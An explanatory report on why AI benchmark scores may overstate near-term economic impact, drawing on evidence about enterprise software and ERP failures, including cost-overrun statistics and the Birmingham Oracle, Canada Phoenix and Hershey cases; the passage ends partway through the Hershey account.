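# Why benchmark capability may overstate AI's real-world impact: evidence from enterprise IT failures

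## What is the gap between a benchmark score and real-world impact?

OpenAI's AI model GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to the company's 2026 release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) found that 37% of respondents to a survey by the consultancy McKinsey credited AI with any contribution to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as in 2025.

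These two figures measure different things at slightly different times, since McKinsey's respondents answered in May and June, before GPT-6 Astra came out. Still, AI models improved a great deal between the 2025 and 2026 surveys, and the share of respondents who saw an effect on profit hardly changed.

One possible explanation comes from the history of enterprise software. For decades, companies and governments have installed large software systems, many of which worked as their makers intended but brought the buyer little benefit, or brought it years late. If these organisations adopt AI in the same way, benchmark scores may be a poor guide to what they will gain, at least for a while.

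### Benchmarks

A benchmark tests AI models on a fixed set of tasks, using a scoring rule chosen in advance. Its creators write the tasks or collect them from sources such as exams and software projects. A program or a human grader applies the rule to each model's work, and the result is usually a percentage. A model's measured capability is how well it does when given the tasks and their inputs. Because the tasks stay the same, researchers can compare different models, including this year's with last year's.

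However, a score applies only to the test it came from. The model that scored 98% on the mathematics problems scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which OpenAI lists among its tests of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which it lists under professional work. Low scores can also rise quickly. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 18.1% on AutomationBench.

Most benchmarks so far cover fairly narrow tasks, such as fixing a bug or solving a mathematics problem, according to *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI can combine many scores into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, because models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on the others, even in subjects that seem unrelated. Epoch AI leaves open whether this happens because AI companies put separate work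 into every subject before each release or because models have some general ability. A high score in mathematics is some evidence about untested office work if models have a general ability, but hardly any if companies worked on each subject separately.

Deployed value is what an organisation gains from using a system regularly, minus all costs, including the time staff spend learning the system and correcting its mistakes. It depends on the organisation as well as the model, so two firms can buy the same model and get very different deployed value, which may be negative for one of them.

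### Enterprise software and ERP

Enterprise software runs the shared work of a whole organisation, such as finance, payroll or orders, unlike a word processor, which one employee can use well while everyone else ignores it. The best-studied kind is enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which joins finance, staff, purchasing, stock and sales in one database. ERP systems are packaged, meaning the vendor sells much the same product to every customer and each customer then adjusts it. The German company SAP dominated this market in the 1990s with its R/3 package. Hitt, Wu and Zhou (2002) note in *Investment in Enterprise Resource Planning* that IBM and Microsoft came to run most of their own business on R/3.

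For example, a salesperson at an imaginary pump manufacturer enters an order for 200 pumps. Such a system checks the customer's credit, reserves the 150 pumps in stock, and adds the other 50 to the factory's production plan. Making them requires more metal castings than the firm has, so the system sends the foundry a purchase order. When the pumps leave the warehouse, it produces the invoice and records the sale in the accounts. Nobody has to enter the order again, because everyone works from the salesperson's original entry.

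Before ERP, the firm would probably have had a separate program for each of these jobs, with people retyping figures from one into the next. Hitt and colleagues say that most ERP buyers already owned software that did the separate jobs, and that ERP attracted them because it connected those jobs. This connection also makes the system hard to install, because an error in one department now spreads to all the others.

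### From purchase to gain

The rollout consists of configuring a system, installing it and bringing it into use. Configuration comes first. The buyer's staff, usually with outside consultants, choose the package's many settings, which determine, for example, whether an order that exceeds the customer's credit limit is stopped or only raises a warning, and who may approve a discount. The next step is data transfer, which moves the customer list, prices and stock records out of the old programs, along with their errors. If the old records show 150 pumps and the shelf holds 120, the new system will accept orders for 30 pumps that do not exist. Integration then connects the ERP system to the software that the firm is keeping, perhaps the warehouse scanners and the haulier's booking site.

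Process change concerns people's jobs more than their computers. At the pump maker, the salesperson used to telephone a planner at the factory and agree a delivery date. Now the system calculates the date from the production plan, and the planner no longer makes that decision. A manager has to decide that the firm will work this way and keep to that decision when people complain. Training covers the new screens, and good training also covers how a wrong figure affects later steps.

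Go-live is the date on which the organisation starts running its real work on the new system. Some organisations switch everything over at once, while others go site by site or run the old system alongside the new one for a time. Many begin with a pilot, a small trial before they decide on full use. After go-live, the system still has to justify its cost in everyday use by people who have other things to do. Suppose the software has no faults, but the warehouse clerk records all the day's dispatches at five o'clock instead of as each lorry leaves. The stock figures are then wrong until evening, and the salesperson soon stops trusting them and goes back to telephoning the factory. Getting work done outside the system, or by using it in ways it wasn't designed for, is called a workaround.

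The licence is often the smaller part of the bill. Hitt and colleagues put the total cost of a typical ERP installation at about $15 million, with about 60% of that, or some $9 million, going on setup, installation and customisation. Installation took 21 months on average, and benefits began after an average of 31. If both averages run from the start of the project, even a buyer whose rollout succeeded typically waited about ten months after installation for the first return. These figures date from the 1990s, and Hitt and colleagues took them from earlier studies. Software that a vendor hosts online now spares the buyer some of the technical work, but the pump maker still has to decide who sets the delivery date.

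### The argument in steps

The case for expecting AI to follow the same course runs as follows.

1. Benchmarks score models on tasks whose inputs someone has already gathered, stated and handed over.
2. To obtain deployed value, an organisation must also change: its data, its processes, and who decides what.
3. Earlier enterprise software often failed at that change, or took years over it, even when the software itself worked.
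4. AI systems pass through the same organisations.
5. Benchmark scores, read as a forecast of gains in the near term, are therefore too optimistic.

Benchmark designers usually supply the inputs, which is easy to check, though a few newer tests leave the model to find what it needs. The need for organisational change is almost self-evident for an ERP system, which is no use to one person alone. It is less obvious for AI, because an employee can open a chatbot, draft a letter in five minutes instead of thirty, and tell nobody. In the survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, 80% of respondents said that AI had made them more productive. But the employer gains from the twenty-five minutes saved only if the employee does something useful with the time or the firm gets the same work done in fewer paid hours, and either usually requires someone to rearrange the work.

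The claim about earlier software is a matter of record, and people have counted failures, overruns and delays for long enough to test it. AI plainly passes through the same organisations, but the argument also assumes that the same difficulties will delay it for about as long. That assumption is the part most open to challenge, because an AI model may be able to correct the pump maker's stock records by itself and write the link to the haulier's site, which no ERP package could do.

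A rival explanation of the gap, which has almost nothing to do with organisations, is that models may not yet do real work well enough. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks that Epoch AI's own staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and judged the output by the standards they would apply to a colleague. The two best models met 65% of the requirements on average, and every task would have been sent back for revision or thrown out. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including newer ones, met the employee standard. Hong and colleagues suggest that this shortfall may be why economic impact lags. A person still has to find and fix the mistakes in such work, which uses up part of the saving.

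Both explanations can be true at once, but they lead to different expectations. If model quality is holding back gains, they should follow soon after each better model, as people hand over the tasks it can now do well enough. If organisations are holding back gains, they will trail the models by years, even on tasks the models do perfectly. Epoch AI has already handed over the making of one simple kind of chart, which fits the first explanation. But this does not settle the matter, because Epoch AI's staff study AI for a living and could change their own routine without asking many people, which would be harder at a hospital or a bank.

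### What "overstate" can mean

Even when a benchmark score is accurate, predicting a company's earnings from it can go wrong, because the prediction also depends on assumptions about the work, the costs and the company. The prediction can be too low as well as too high. Hong and colleagues expect much more economic impact once models reach the human standard on more tasks. If they are right, the last few points on a test may be worth more to an employer than all the points before them.

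When benchmark scores lead people to overestimate AI's real-world impact, the error may be in the impact's final size, its timing, or its spread across organisations. People often confuse these errors. To distinguish them, suppose that a forecaster impressed by test scores expects each of 100 similar firms to save $1 million a year within two years, or $100 million a year in total.

The forecast overstates the eventual savings if they level off at $400,000 a firm. That could happen if the tested tasks are a small part of the job or if checking the output costs too much. The record of enterprise software supports a pessimistic view of the eventual savings only if organisations that fail at first either give up or fail again.

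If every firm reaches $1 million, but only in the eighth year, the forecaster was right about the size and wrong about the timing. A lender who counted on the savings in the second year could lose a lot of money, even if the forecast later looks sound. The numbered argument applies most directly to this kind of error. If benefits take about 31 months to appear, as Hitt and colleagues report for ERP, a survey taken one year into a project would find none, even at firms whose projects were going well.

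A forecast that a hundred firms will save $100 million in total can be exactly right even if twenty firms save $5 million each and the other eighty save nothing. That forecast is useless to a manager at one of the eighty. We would expect uneven results like this if organisations differ in how well they change. There is a hint of this in the McKinsey survey, where about 6% of respondents credited AI with at least 5% of operating profit and called its effect significant.

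The 37% in the same survey does not show which of these possibilities is correct. A respondent who sees no effect on profit may see one in two years, or never. The figure also counts respondents rather than money, so it would stay the same even if the organisations that had already gained from AI were gaining more every year.

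## How often do enterprise software projects fail?

Published success rates for software projects range from 16% to about 90%. The rates vary so widely because researchers define success differently and ask different people. Most researchers also count IT projects of every kind, not just ERP projects.

### The Standish Group's figures

The lowest and most famous success rate comes from the Standish Group's *CHAOS* (1995). The American research firm surveyed 365 IT executives about 8,380 applications. It classed 16.2% of projects as successful, meaning they finished on time and on budget with every feature in the original specification. Another 52.7% were "challenged", meaning they went into operation late, over budget and with fewer features. The remaining 31.1% were "impaired", a label the firm later changed to "failed", meaning the organisation cancelled them during development.

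The last two groups, challenged and cancelled projects, add up to a failure rate of 84%, but many of these projects missed their targets by fairly little. In 47% of responses, the cost overrun was 50% or less. The firm's average of 189% is the ratio of actual to estimated cost, so the average overrun was 89%.

The success rate then rose. The Standish Group (1999) reported 27% for 1996 and 26% for 1998, while the share of cancelled projects rose from 31% to 40% and then fell to 28%. Success depended heavily on size. In 1998, 55% of projects that cost under $750,000 succeeded, and none that cost over $10 million did. The typical ERP installation of the 1990s cost about $15 million, which would put it in the group with no successes. This is probably due more to the definition of success than to ERP itself, since a project that lasts three years and has thousands of features will almost certainly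 miss at least one of its original targets.

The Standish Group's *CHAOS Report 2015* (2015) changed the definition of a successful project. A project still had to be on time and on budget, but it now had to produce a satisfactory result instead of the original list of features. The firm had found that customers were happier when they got much less than they had first specified, and that they never used most features. Of the projects from 2015, 36% succeeded by the old definition and 29% by the new one. The failed share was 19% under both. For 2020, the firm reported that 31% of projects were successful, 50% challenged and 19% failed. The rise in the success rate from 16% to 31% is not a measure of progress, because the first figure uses the old definition and the second uses the new one.

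### Objections to the definition

In *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures*, Eveleens and Verhoef (2010) applied the Standish definitions to their own data, 5,457 forecasts for 1,211 real projects worth hundreds of millions of euros. They found that the Standish figures did not reflect the reality of these projects at all, and they raised four objections to how Standish produced them.

Eveleens and Verhoef call Standish's definitions misleading because they measure only how accurately someone predicted cost, time and features. A payroll system that costs 5% more than planned and then runs well for twenty years counts as "challenged". The definitions are also one-sided, because they count overruns against a project but ignore underruns. A manager who asks for $2 million and spends $1 million has a success, while a colleague who asks for $1 million and spends $1.05 million does not,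 though the colleague's forecast was far better. An organisation that manages by this measure therefore encourages its managers to pad their estimates. Some organisations also habitually forecast too high and others too low. Standish averaged their figures without knowing the bias of each, and Eveleens and Verhoef consider the result meaningless.

Robert Glass, writing in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, questioned how Standish had collected its data. Two researchers had found a passage in which Standish described contacting executives and "asking them to share failure stories", a request that would bias the sample toward failures. Glass could not tell how much of the study's data came from that request, and Standish had repeatedly turned away researchers who asked about its methods.

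Success looks much more common under a looser standard. For *Assessing IT Project Success*, Varajão and Trigo asked 193 project managers to rate the last project they had completed for an outside client from 1 (total failure) to 7 (total success). About 90% gave a rating above the midpoint. This sample probably leans towards success as much as the Standish sample leaned towards failure, since the managers worked on the suppliers' side, rated their own projects and could not choose a cancelled one. However, they also reported some facts that are harder to exaggerate. In 82% of cases the client was using what the project had delivered, and in 58% the client had since ordered another project.

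The managers' ratings also suggest that people who are given no definition of success judge a project more by its benefits to the client than by whether it kept to its budget. Overall success had a correlation of 0.75 with client benefits and 0.36 with keeping to the budget, where 1 is a perfect match.

### What the projects cost

Researchers can avoid some of these arguments by comparing what each project cost with what its owners expected. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) does this using the largest collection of its kind, 5,392 projects that finished between 2002 and 2014 at a total cost of $56.5 billion. About half came from US government agencies, through freedom of information requests, and the rest from companies willing to share their records. For 4,677 projects, the data include both the actual cost and the estimate in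 the final business case, on which the organisation based its decision to go ahead. The actual cost excludes maintenance and operation after the project ends.

The median project came in on budget, with a ratio of actual to estimated cost of 1.0. Only 40% of projects cost more than estimated, but the mean ratio was 1.8. ERP projects did better than the rest, with a median of 0.9, or about 10% under budget, and a mean of 1.3. It is not entirely clear which projects were classed as ERP, because they make up 19% of the sample according to the article's text but 34% (1,612) of the projects with a known cost ratio in its data.

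A mean far above the median indicates that a few projects went very badly wrong. Smaller studies had also found this pattern. *Double Whammy* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2013) describes one organisation whose 867 projects went over budget by 286% on average, although its median project came in 38% under budget. At another organisation, with 140 projects, the mean was 16% over budget and the median 2% under.

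Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2012), in *Overspend?*, looked at 1,355 public projects with an average budget of $130 million. The typical project was on budget but took 24% longer than planned. However, 18% of projects overran their budgets by more than a quarter, and these typically cost 2.3 times their budgets. If costs had followed a bell curve based on the ordinary projects, less than 1% would have had overruns that large.

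The evidence is mixed on whether buying packaged software reduces the risk. In the public projects, about a quarter of those using standard software overran by more than 25%, compared with 18% of those using custom software. The Standish Group found the opposite for 2011 to 2015. By its newer definition of success, 57% of projects that installed a purchased application unmodified succeeded, compared with 42% of those that modified one and 22% or 23% of those that wrote the software from scratch. The samples and measures differ, so neither result refutes the other. The Standish result may also partly reflect the kind of buyer who can use a package unmodified.

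### The fat tail

For projects that cost more than twice their estimates, Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that the cost ratios follow a power law. This is a distribution in which the share of cases above a given value falls by the same factor every time the value doubles. If x is the cost ratio, their fitted curve for x above 2.0 is:

density at x = 0.65 × (x / 2.0)^(−2.3)

The exponent, 2.3, controls how quickly large overruns become rare, and a smaller exponent means a fatter tail. Adding up everything beyond x gives a more useful formula, in which the exponent is smaller by one:

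share of these projects above x = (x / 2.0)^(−1.3)

For x = 4, the formula gives 2^(−1.3), or about 0.41, so about 41% of the projects that cost more than double their estimate also cost more than four times the estimate. For x = 10, it gives 5^(−1.3), or about 0.12, so about 12% of those projects cost more than ten times the estimate.

The article puts the share of observations in this tail at 26.5%. *Author's clarification* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2023) explains that this percentage refers only to projects that went over budget. Of those 1,870 projects, 495 cost more than twice the estimate, which is 10.6% of all 4,677 projects.

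The table below shows how many of the 4,677 projects we would expect above each cost ratio under the fitted law and under a bell curve. The bell curve is centred on 1.0 and is wide enough to put as many projects above 2.0 as the fitted law does. This width is generous to the bell curve, because it would also give about a tenth of projects a cost below zero.

| Actual cost | Power law | Bell curve |
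|---|---|---|
| More than 2 times the estimate | 495 | 495 |
| More than 4 times | 201 | fewer than 1 |
| More than 10 times | 61 | 0 |
| More than 20 times | 25 | 0 |

A manager who assumed a bell curve would therefore treat a fourfold overrun as practically impossible, although about one project in 23 has one. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found even more projects above ten times the estimate than a power law predicts. The highest ratio of actual to estimated cost, about 280, came from a workflow customisation project that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000. But small projects do not explain the tail, which looked much the same when the researchers split the sample into small, medium and large projects.

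Under the fitted law, projects in the tail cost an average of about 8.7 times their estimates (2.0 × 1.3 / 0.3). Half of them cost less than 3.4 times their estimates, so even within this group a few extreme cases pull up the average. If the 495 projects did average 8.7, the other 4,182 must have averaged about 1.0 to produce the overall mean of 1.8. Roughly a tenth of the projects would then account for the entire average overrun.

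That average of 8.7 is much less certain than it looks. When Flyvbjerg and colleagues refitted the law to random resamplings of their data, the exponent averaged 2.35, with a standard deviation of 0.20. With the cut-off still at 2.0, the tail average would be 5.6 for an exponent of 2.55 and 15.3 for an exponent of 2.15. The variance, the usual measure of spread, is infinite for any exponent of 3 or less, so standard deviations of cost ratios are little help in planning.

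The researchers go further and write that IT projects have no average overrun. Their sample had an average of 1.8, but they mean that the average would keep rising as more projects were added, because a project with an even larger overrun would eventually be among them. This happens if the exponent is below 2, as it was when they fitted only the projects above a cut-off somewhere between 7.1 and 18.8. By the main fitted law, however, fewer than a hundred of their projects lie above 7.1, which is a small sample for such a strong claim.

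Average overruns are likely to differ a lot between samples. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) reported an average overrun of 27% across 1,471 projects, compared with 80% in the larger, later sample. One in six of the earlier projects overran by an average of 200%, so the other five-sixths must have come in about 8% under budget on average. The later data show much the same pattern.

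Other fat-tailed curves might describe the costs nearly as well. Flyvbjerg and colleagues tested the most common alternative, the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the cost ratio follows a bell curve. Their data differed significantly from it but not from a power law. This result doesn't prove that the power law is exactly right, but for setting a budget, the choice of curve matters less than the count of 495 projects, which doesn't depend on the curve.

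Delays have a thinner tail than cost overruns. For the 962 projects with known planned and actual durations, the exponent was 3.3. This implies that only about 20% of projects that take more than twice as long as planned also take more than four times as long, half the corresponding share for cost. Delays are still very common, though. In a survey of finance chiefs that Budzier and Flyvbjerg cite in *Double Whammy*, 35% of finance IT projects were on budget but only 7% were on time, and 68% had major delays.

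### Chain reactions

Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that costs behave like this because problems spread from one part of a system to the parts connected to it. They borrow the idea from a model of forest fires in which lightning strikes one clump of trees and the fire spreads to every clump next to it. The damage depends mostly on how the clumps connect.

To test whether this could produce a power law, they simulated a project with 300 components, roughly the number of applications in the investment banking division of one European bank. Each component should cost one unit. Of the 300, 148 affect no other components, 150 affect between one and five others, and two hubs affect 25 and 75. In each run, the computer picks one component at random and gives it an overrun of between 0.1 and 280 units. Every component it affects gets the same overrun and passes it on, until no more components are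 affected.

Suppose a project estimated at 300 units has an initial overrun of 100 units. If the overrun is in an isolated component, the project costs 400 units, or 1.33 times the estimate. If the same overrun is in the larger hub, at least 76 components overrun by 100 units each, and the project costs at least 7,900 units, or 26 times the estimate.

After 5,000 runs, the simulated cost ratios fitted a power law with an exponent of 2.5, close to the 2.3 in the real data. But the fit held only for ratios above 28.7, whereas the power law in the real data starts at 2.0 and, in the main fit, would put only about 15 of the 4,677 projects above 28.7. The researchers also assumed that an overrun passes on at full strength and that no manager steps in to stop it. The simulation shows that chain reactions could produce a fat tail, but the researchers acknowledge that they have not tested the mechanism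 on actual projects.

ERP systems don't fit this explanation well. They connect almost everything in a firm, so they should be especially prone to chain reactions, yet ERP projects had the lowest mean cost ratio of any project type in the sample. Perhaps the vendor has already made the parts of the package work together, and the risky connections are the ones to the buyer's other software. But the tails did not differ significantly between project types, so the lower mean may also be partly due to chance.

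### Projects missing from the data

Flyvbjerg and colleagues approached 367 firms, and only 29 agreed to take part. Some of the 29 were consultancies or software suppliers with many clients, so the private records cover 872 firms. The researchers included only firms that formally tracked their costs. They suspect that such firms run their projects better than most. If so, projects in general do worse than the ones they studied.

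The sample leaves out cancelled projects, since organisations rarely keep final figures for them. Including them could greatly raise the share of bad outcomes. Suppose that organisations cancel 19% of the projects they start, which is the failed share in Standish's 2015 figures. Of every 100 projects, 19 would be cancelled and, at the sample's rate, about 9 of the remaining 81 would cost more than double. That makes 28 bad outcomes, compared with 11 per 100 when only finished projects are counted. The 19% is too doubtful to rely on, for the reasons that Eveleens, Verhoef and Glass gave, but even half that rate would roughly double the number of bad outcomes.

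Cancelling a project can be a good decision. In 1999 the Standish Group praised organisations for killing troubled projects quickly, even though it counted each cancelled project as a failure. A firm that stops after spending $200,000 on a bad idea loses much less than one that finishes it for $5 million.

The estimates are another weakness in the data. Eveleens and Verhoef's objection to averaging forecasts with unknown biases also applies to cost ratios, because a padded estimate lowers the ratio of actual to estimated cost. Flyvbjerg and colleagues report that estimating practices were similar across their projects and that estimates usually included no more than 15% for contingencies. They also describe budgets as negotiated within the organisation, so some estimates could be padded and others too optimistic. Neither bias would make an ordinary project cost ten times its estimate, so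 the evidence for extreme overruns is more reliable than the median.

### Budget and benefit

A project with a cost ratio of 1.0 may still have a poor result. Budzier and Flyvbjerg found that half of all public IT projects over four years had their budgets cut, by an average of 75%. An agency that spends a quarter of its original budget has a cost ratio of 0.25, which looks like a saving, but it has probably received only a fraction of the system it wanted. The Standish Group also saw many projects that met their targets for time, budget and features but left the customer dissatisfied.

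Costs affect deployed value. Suppose a firm budgets $15 million for an ERP system and expects it to bring in $20 million over its lifetime. At a cost ratio of 1.3, the firm pays $19.5 million and still comes out slightly ahead. At 4, it pays $60 million and would have been much better off keeping its old programs. But it could also pay exactly $15 million for a system that its staff work around, and lose nearly all of it. Cost records don't show whether surviving systems pay off after go-live.

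An insurance company's project manager told the Standish Group about a project that delivered its application two years late. The application would have been useless even if the project had finished on budget, because the company had stopped selling the product it was built for more than a year earlier.

The cost data indicate that a typical finished project costs close to what was budgeted, while about one in ten costs more than double its budget and a few cost enough to ruin the buyer. The data neither confirm nor refute the claim that earlier software often failed because organisations did not change enough to use it. The case for expecting AI to disappoint in the near term relies on that claim.

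## What went wrong in the best-documented failures?

Records of cost and delay seldom explain why a project went wrong. The best evidence of causes comes from individual projects that auditors, reporters or academics examined closely. Birmingham City Council, the Canadian government and the chocolate maker Hershey each bought packaged software that other organisations were already using, and each was in serious trouble within months of starting to use it. By contrast, Cisco, a maker of networking equipment, installed an ERP system in nine months and within budget.

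### Birmingham City Council

Birmingham's council, the largest in Europe, had run its finances, purchasing and payroll on an SAP system since 1999 and customised it over the years. In July 2019 it announced it would switch to Oracle Fusion, an ERP package that Oracle hosts online. The business case put the cost at £19.965 million, according to Novaknown's *Birmingham's £128m Oracle Failure Lands on Residents, Not Suppliers* (2026). The council planned to go live by February 2021 and had set aside just £1 million for contingencies, according to The Stack's *Cost of Birmingham's botched SAP to Oracle migration continues to balloon*.

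The old system cost £5.1 million a year, and the council expected Oracle to save £10.9 million over nine years, according to Computer Weekly's *Auditor*. Novaknown puts the planned savings at £27 million. By either figure, a modest overrun would have exceeded the savings.

Birmingham councillors approved the project on the understanding that the council would "adopt" Oracle's software, with staff changing how they worked to suit its standard processes. Officers, the council's paid managers, then moved towards "adapting" the software, customising it to suit the council's existing processes. According to Birmingham City Council's *Plan to stabilise and optimise council IT systems due for Cabinet approval* (2023), this shift severely affected the council's ability to install the system properly.

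Customising caused harm in bank reconciliation, the routine job of matching each payment on the bank statement to an entry in the accounts. Birmingham used a custom-built tool for this job, and it did not work. If a resident pays £150 towards a council tax bill, for example, the council has to find that resident's account and reduce the debt, or it may chase a person who has already paid.

The council went live in April 2022, fourteen months late. Grant Thornton, the council's auditor, published its investigation of the project in February 2025. Mark Stocks, who led the audit team, told councillors that the system had not been ready but that every supplier had advised going live, according to Computer Weekly's *Why did IT suppliers allow Birmingham City Council to go live* (2025). The suppliers had attached caveats, and Stocks thought the council should have looked into them.

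Staff were struggling with bank reconciliation and had reported that they could not test accounts receivable, which tracks money owed to the council, or parts of the general ledger, which holds the main accounts. People were still requesting changes to the system. Testers had finished their work in many areas and had prioritized payroll, but some essential functions ranked lower on the list of risks and got too little attention.

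Computing's *Catastrophic Birmingham City Council Oracle Fusion deployment went live* recounts that the senior officers and supplier staff who could have stopped the launch were under pressure to keep to the budget, avoid another delay and protect their reputations. The auditors, Grant Thornton, thought this had probably made them reluctant to challenge the plan. They also found that the council lacked the skills to check its suppliers' work.

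Parts of the new system did work, and by June 2023 the council had used it to pay suppliers £2.5 billion. But staff had to assign many transactions to the right accounts by hand, and the backlog made it hard for the council to close its 2022/23 accounts. Novaknown reports that about £2 billion of transactions went to the wrong place and that the council ran for more than 18 months without the audit trails that help detect fraud. The HR department struggled to track renewals of criminal-record checks and went back to manual processes, starting with checks on staff who worked with children and vulnerable adults. Head teachers waited months to learn their budgets, and some schools faced threats of bailiffs over unpaid bills, according to Schools Week's *Birmingham withdraws schools from £100m IT system*.

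The council says that senior officers and councillors discovered the full extent of the problems only in April 2023, a year after the system went live. Grant Thornton found that officers had known about the problems throughout 2022, but it found no report that clearly told councillors about them. Local Government Lawyer's *Auditors highlight poor oversight and reporting at city council* reports that the auditors described a culture in which bad news was unwelcome or officers were uncomfortable giving it. Earlier warnings might have limited the damage but would probably not have rescued the system. Say's *Auditor’s report highlights failings in Birmingham City Council ERP programme* reports that Grant Thornton thought the system's faults were so fundamental that the council would still have had to install it again.

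The second attempt also ran late. The council moved the relaunch from April 2026 to July, and the rebuilt system went live in August. For bank reconciliation, the council replaced its custom-built tool with a product from another software company. In November the programme director reported that the system had no "showstopper" faults, according to Novaknown. This is encouraging, but it is the council's own assessment after only three months.

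By November 2026, the two attempts had cost £128.1 million, or 6.4 times the original estimate. Under the power law that Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted to their projects, only about 2% of finished projects have a ratio that high. The comparison is not exact. The council's wider forecast of £144 million, which runs to 2027/28, includes the cost of supporting the live system, as its finance director told councillors (Brock, 2026, *Councillor slams ‘lack of respect’ over delay*). Flyvbjerg and colleagues left such costs out. On the other hand, the original £20 million was for a larger system that also covered schools, which the council dropped from the rebuild.

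Residents and council staff have borne most of the cost. Novaknown found no public record of a legal claim against any supplier or a payment from one. Oracle won a further contract, worth almost £10 million, to help with the repair. Grant Thornton's separate report on the suppliers remains confidential because it could matter in a legal case. The published findings therefore cover the council's mistakes in much more detail than the suppliers'.

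Oracle's software can work for a council. At East Sussex County Council, the first group of Oracle modules is live and the finance team has received them well, according to the chief operating officer's update in the council's *Audit Committee Oracle Subgroup* (2026). The Vale of Glamorgan Council in Wales hired Evosys, one of the two firms that installed Birmingham's system, to install Oracle Fusion. The system went live in April 2023, two years late and at a much higher cost than planned, according to the council's *Oracle Fusion Implementation*. Birmingham's difficulties were therefore extreme, but some were not unique to it.

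### Did Oracle bankrupt Birmingham?

In September 2023, Birmingham's finance chief issued a section 114 notice, the formal warning that an English council cannot balance its budget. People often call this bankruptcy, although a council cannot be wound up like a company. The notice listed an £87 million overspend that year and a projected £760 million bill for equal pay claims, which arose because the council had paid women less than men for work of equal value.

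Grant Thornton called the Oracle failure a contributory factor in the council's financial position, rather than a fundamental one. According to a University of Sheffield summary, *Value for money and accountability* (Brackley and Leaver, 2024) instead blamed the crisis mainly on Oracle, along with cuts in central government funding and growing demand for services, and attributed very little of the deficit to equal pay.

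Much of the dispute is about whether the equal pay figure was right. *Birmingham City Council's S114 notice under scrutiny* (Eichler and Lepone, 2025) reports that 35 accounting experts and academics signed a letter in October 2025 calling the information behind the notice unaudited and materially incorrect. The commissioners sent by the government to oversee the council defended the notice. Their *Commissioners' statement on section 114 declaration* (Birmingham City Council Commissioners, 2025) said that both figures had been reasonable and that the council also had a £375 million gap in its 2024/25 budget, with no savings identified to close it.

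The commissioners put the debt from Oracle at £150 million. If their figures are right, Oracle's direct cost cannot explain a gap of £375 million in one year, especially since the council spread that cost over several years. The indirect costs are harder to measure. According to Novaknown, the council wrote off £69 million of planned savings in 2023/24. The Audit Reform Lab, the Sheffield research group to which Brackley and Leaver belonged, put the total damage at £216.5 million by April 2026, including lost savings and weaker tax collection. The failure also left the council without reliable accounts just when it needed to know how much money it had.

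None of the main parties is entirely neutral. Grant Thornton was the council's auditor during the crisis, and Brackley and Leaver criticised its work. Grant Thornton (2024) replied that their report was significantly inaccurate and misleading about the auditor's role. The commissioners are defending a programme of cuts and asset sales that depends on the notice being justified. It seems safe to say that Oracle made the crisis worse, but not that the council would have stayed solvent without it. The later cuts and tax rises should not all be counted as costs of the software.

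### Canada's Phoenix pay system

In 2009 the Canadian government set out to replace its 40-year-old pay system for about 290,000 federal employees and move the pay staff of 46 departments and agencies to one centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. The plan had a budget of C$310 million, half of it for the new software, and the government expected to save about C$70 million a year. It chose PeopleSoft, Oracle's widely used HR and payroll package, and hired IBM to adapt it into a system called Phoenix.

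The decisive mistake came four years before the system went live, as the Auditor General of Canada explained in *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018). In 2012 IBM estimated that building and installing the software would cost C$274 million, but only C$155 million was available. The officials running the project removed or postponed some functions, cut its staff and shortened the schedule rather than ask for more money. One function they removed was processing retroactive pay, which employees are owed when, for example, a union agreement raises last year's wages.

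These officials also cancelled a pilot with one department, which could have revealed the problems while they affected relatively few people. They never tested Phoenix as a whole before going live. When they briefed their department's most senior official shortly before the launch, they left out serious problems they knew about. Phoenix went live in two stages, in February and April 2016.

By then the government had eliminated about 1,200 pay adviser jobs in the departments and replaced them with a much smaller staff in Miramichi. Many of the new staff had little experience, and the new system needed more manual work than the old one. The planned savings depended on cutting the adviser jobs, but the government cut them before it knew whether the software could do the work.

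Employees were underpaid, overpaid or sometimes not paid at all. In *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017), the Auditor General found that 62% of a sample of employees had been paid incorrectly at least once during the 2016–17 financial year. By June 2017, the outstanding errors totalled more than C$500 million. This figure adds underpayments and overpayments together, so it is not the government's net loss.

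Employees and taxpayers bore most of the cost of Phoenix, the Canadian government's payroll system. In 2018 a Canadian Senate committee expected the unplanned costs to reach C$2.2 billion by 2023. Recovering that amount would have taken the government more than 30 years, even if it had achieved all its planned savings. The government was still using Phoenix to pay federal staff in 2025, when it selected Dayforce, another commercial package, to replace it.

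The Auditor General called Phoenix "an incomprehensible failure of project management and oversight". As in Birmingham, the people running the project put the budget and the deadline first, and their superiors did not get an honest account of the risks.

### Hershey's missed Halloween

Hershey's project was smaller and better funded, and the company recovered much faster. In the late 1990s, it spent about $112 million on a new system for taking orders, planning deliveries and running its warehouses. The system combined SAP's R/3 with planning software from Manugistics and customer management software from Siebel. Other companies used each of these products, but Hershey had to make all three work together.

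Hershey wanted to finish its new system before 2000, when many older programs were expected to mishandle dates. According to trade press accounts, it compressed a project that should have taken 48 months into 30. It planned to go live in April 1999, when candy sales are slow, but the launch slipped to July, when retailers begin ordering for Halloween. The company then switched over to several major parts of the system at once.

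Orders stopped reaching the warehouses properly, and Hershey could not deliver about $100 million of sweets in time for Halloween, even though it had much of the stock. One explanation is that workers had always stored extra stock wherever they could find room during the busy season, and nobody had entered all of these places into the new system. The old process had relied on people knowing where things were, but the new system had no record of stock kept in the missing places.

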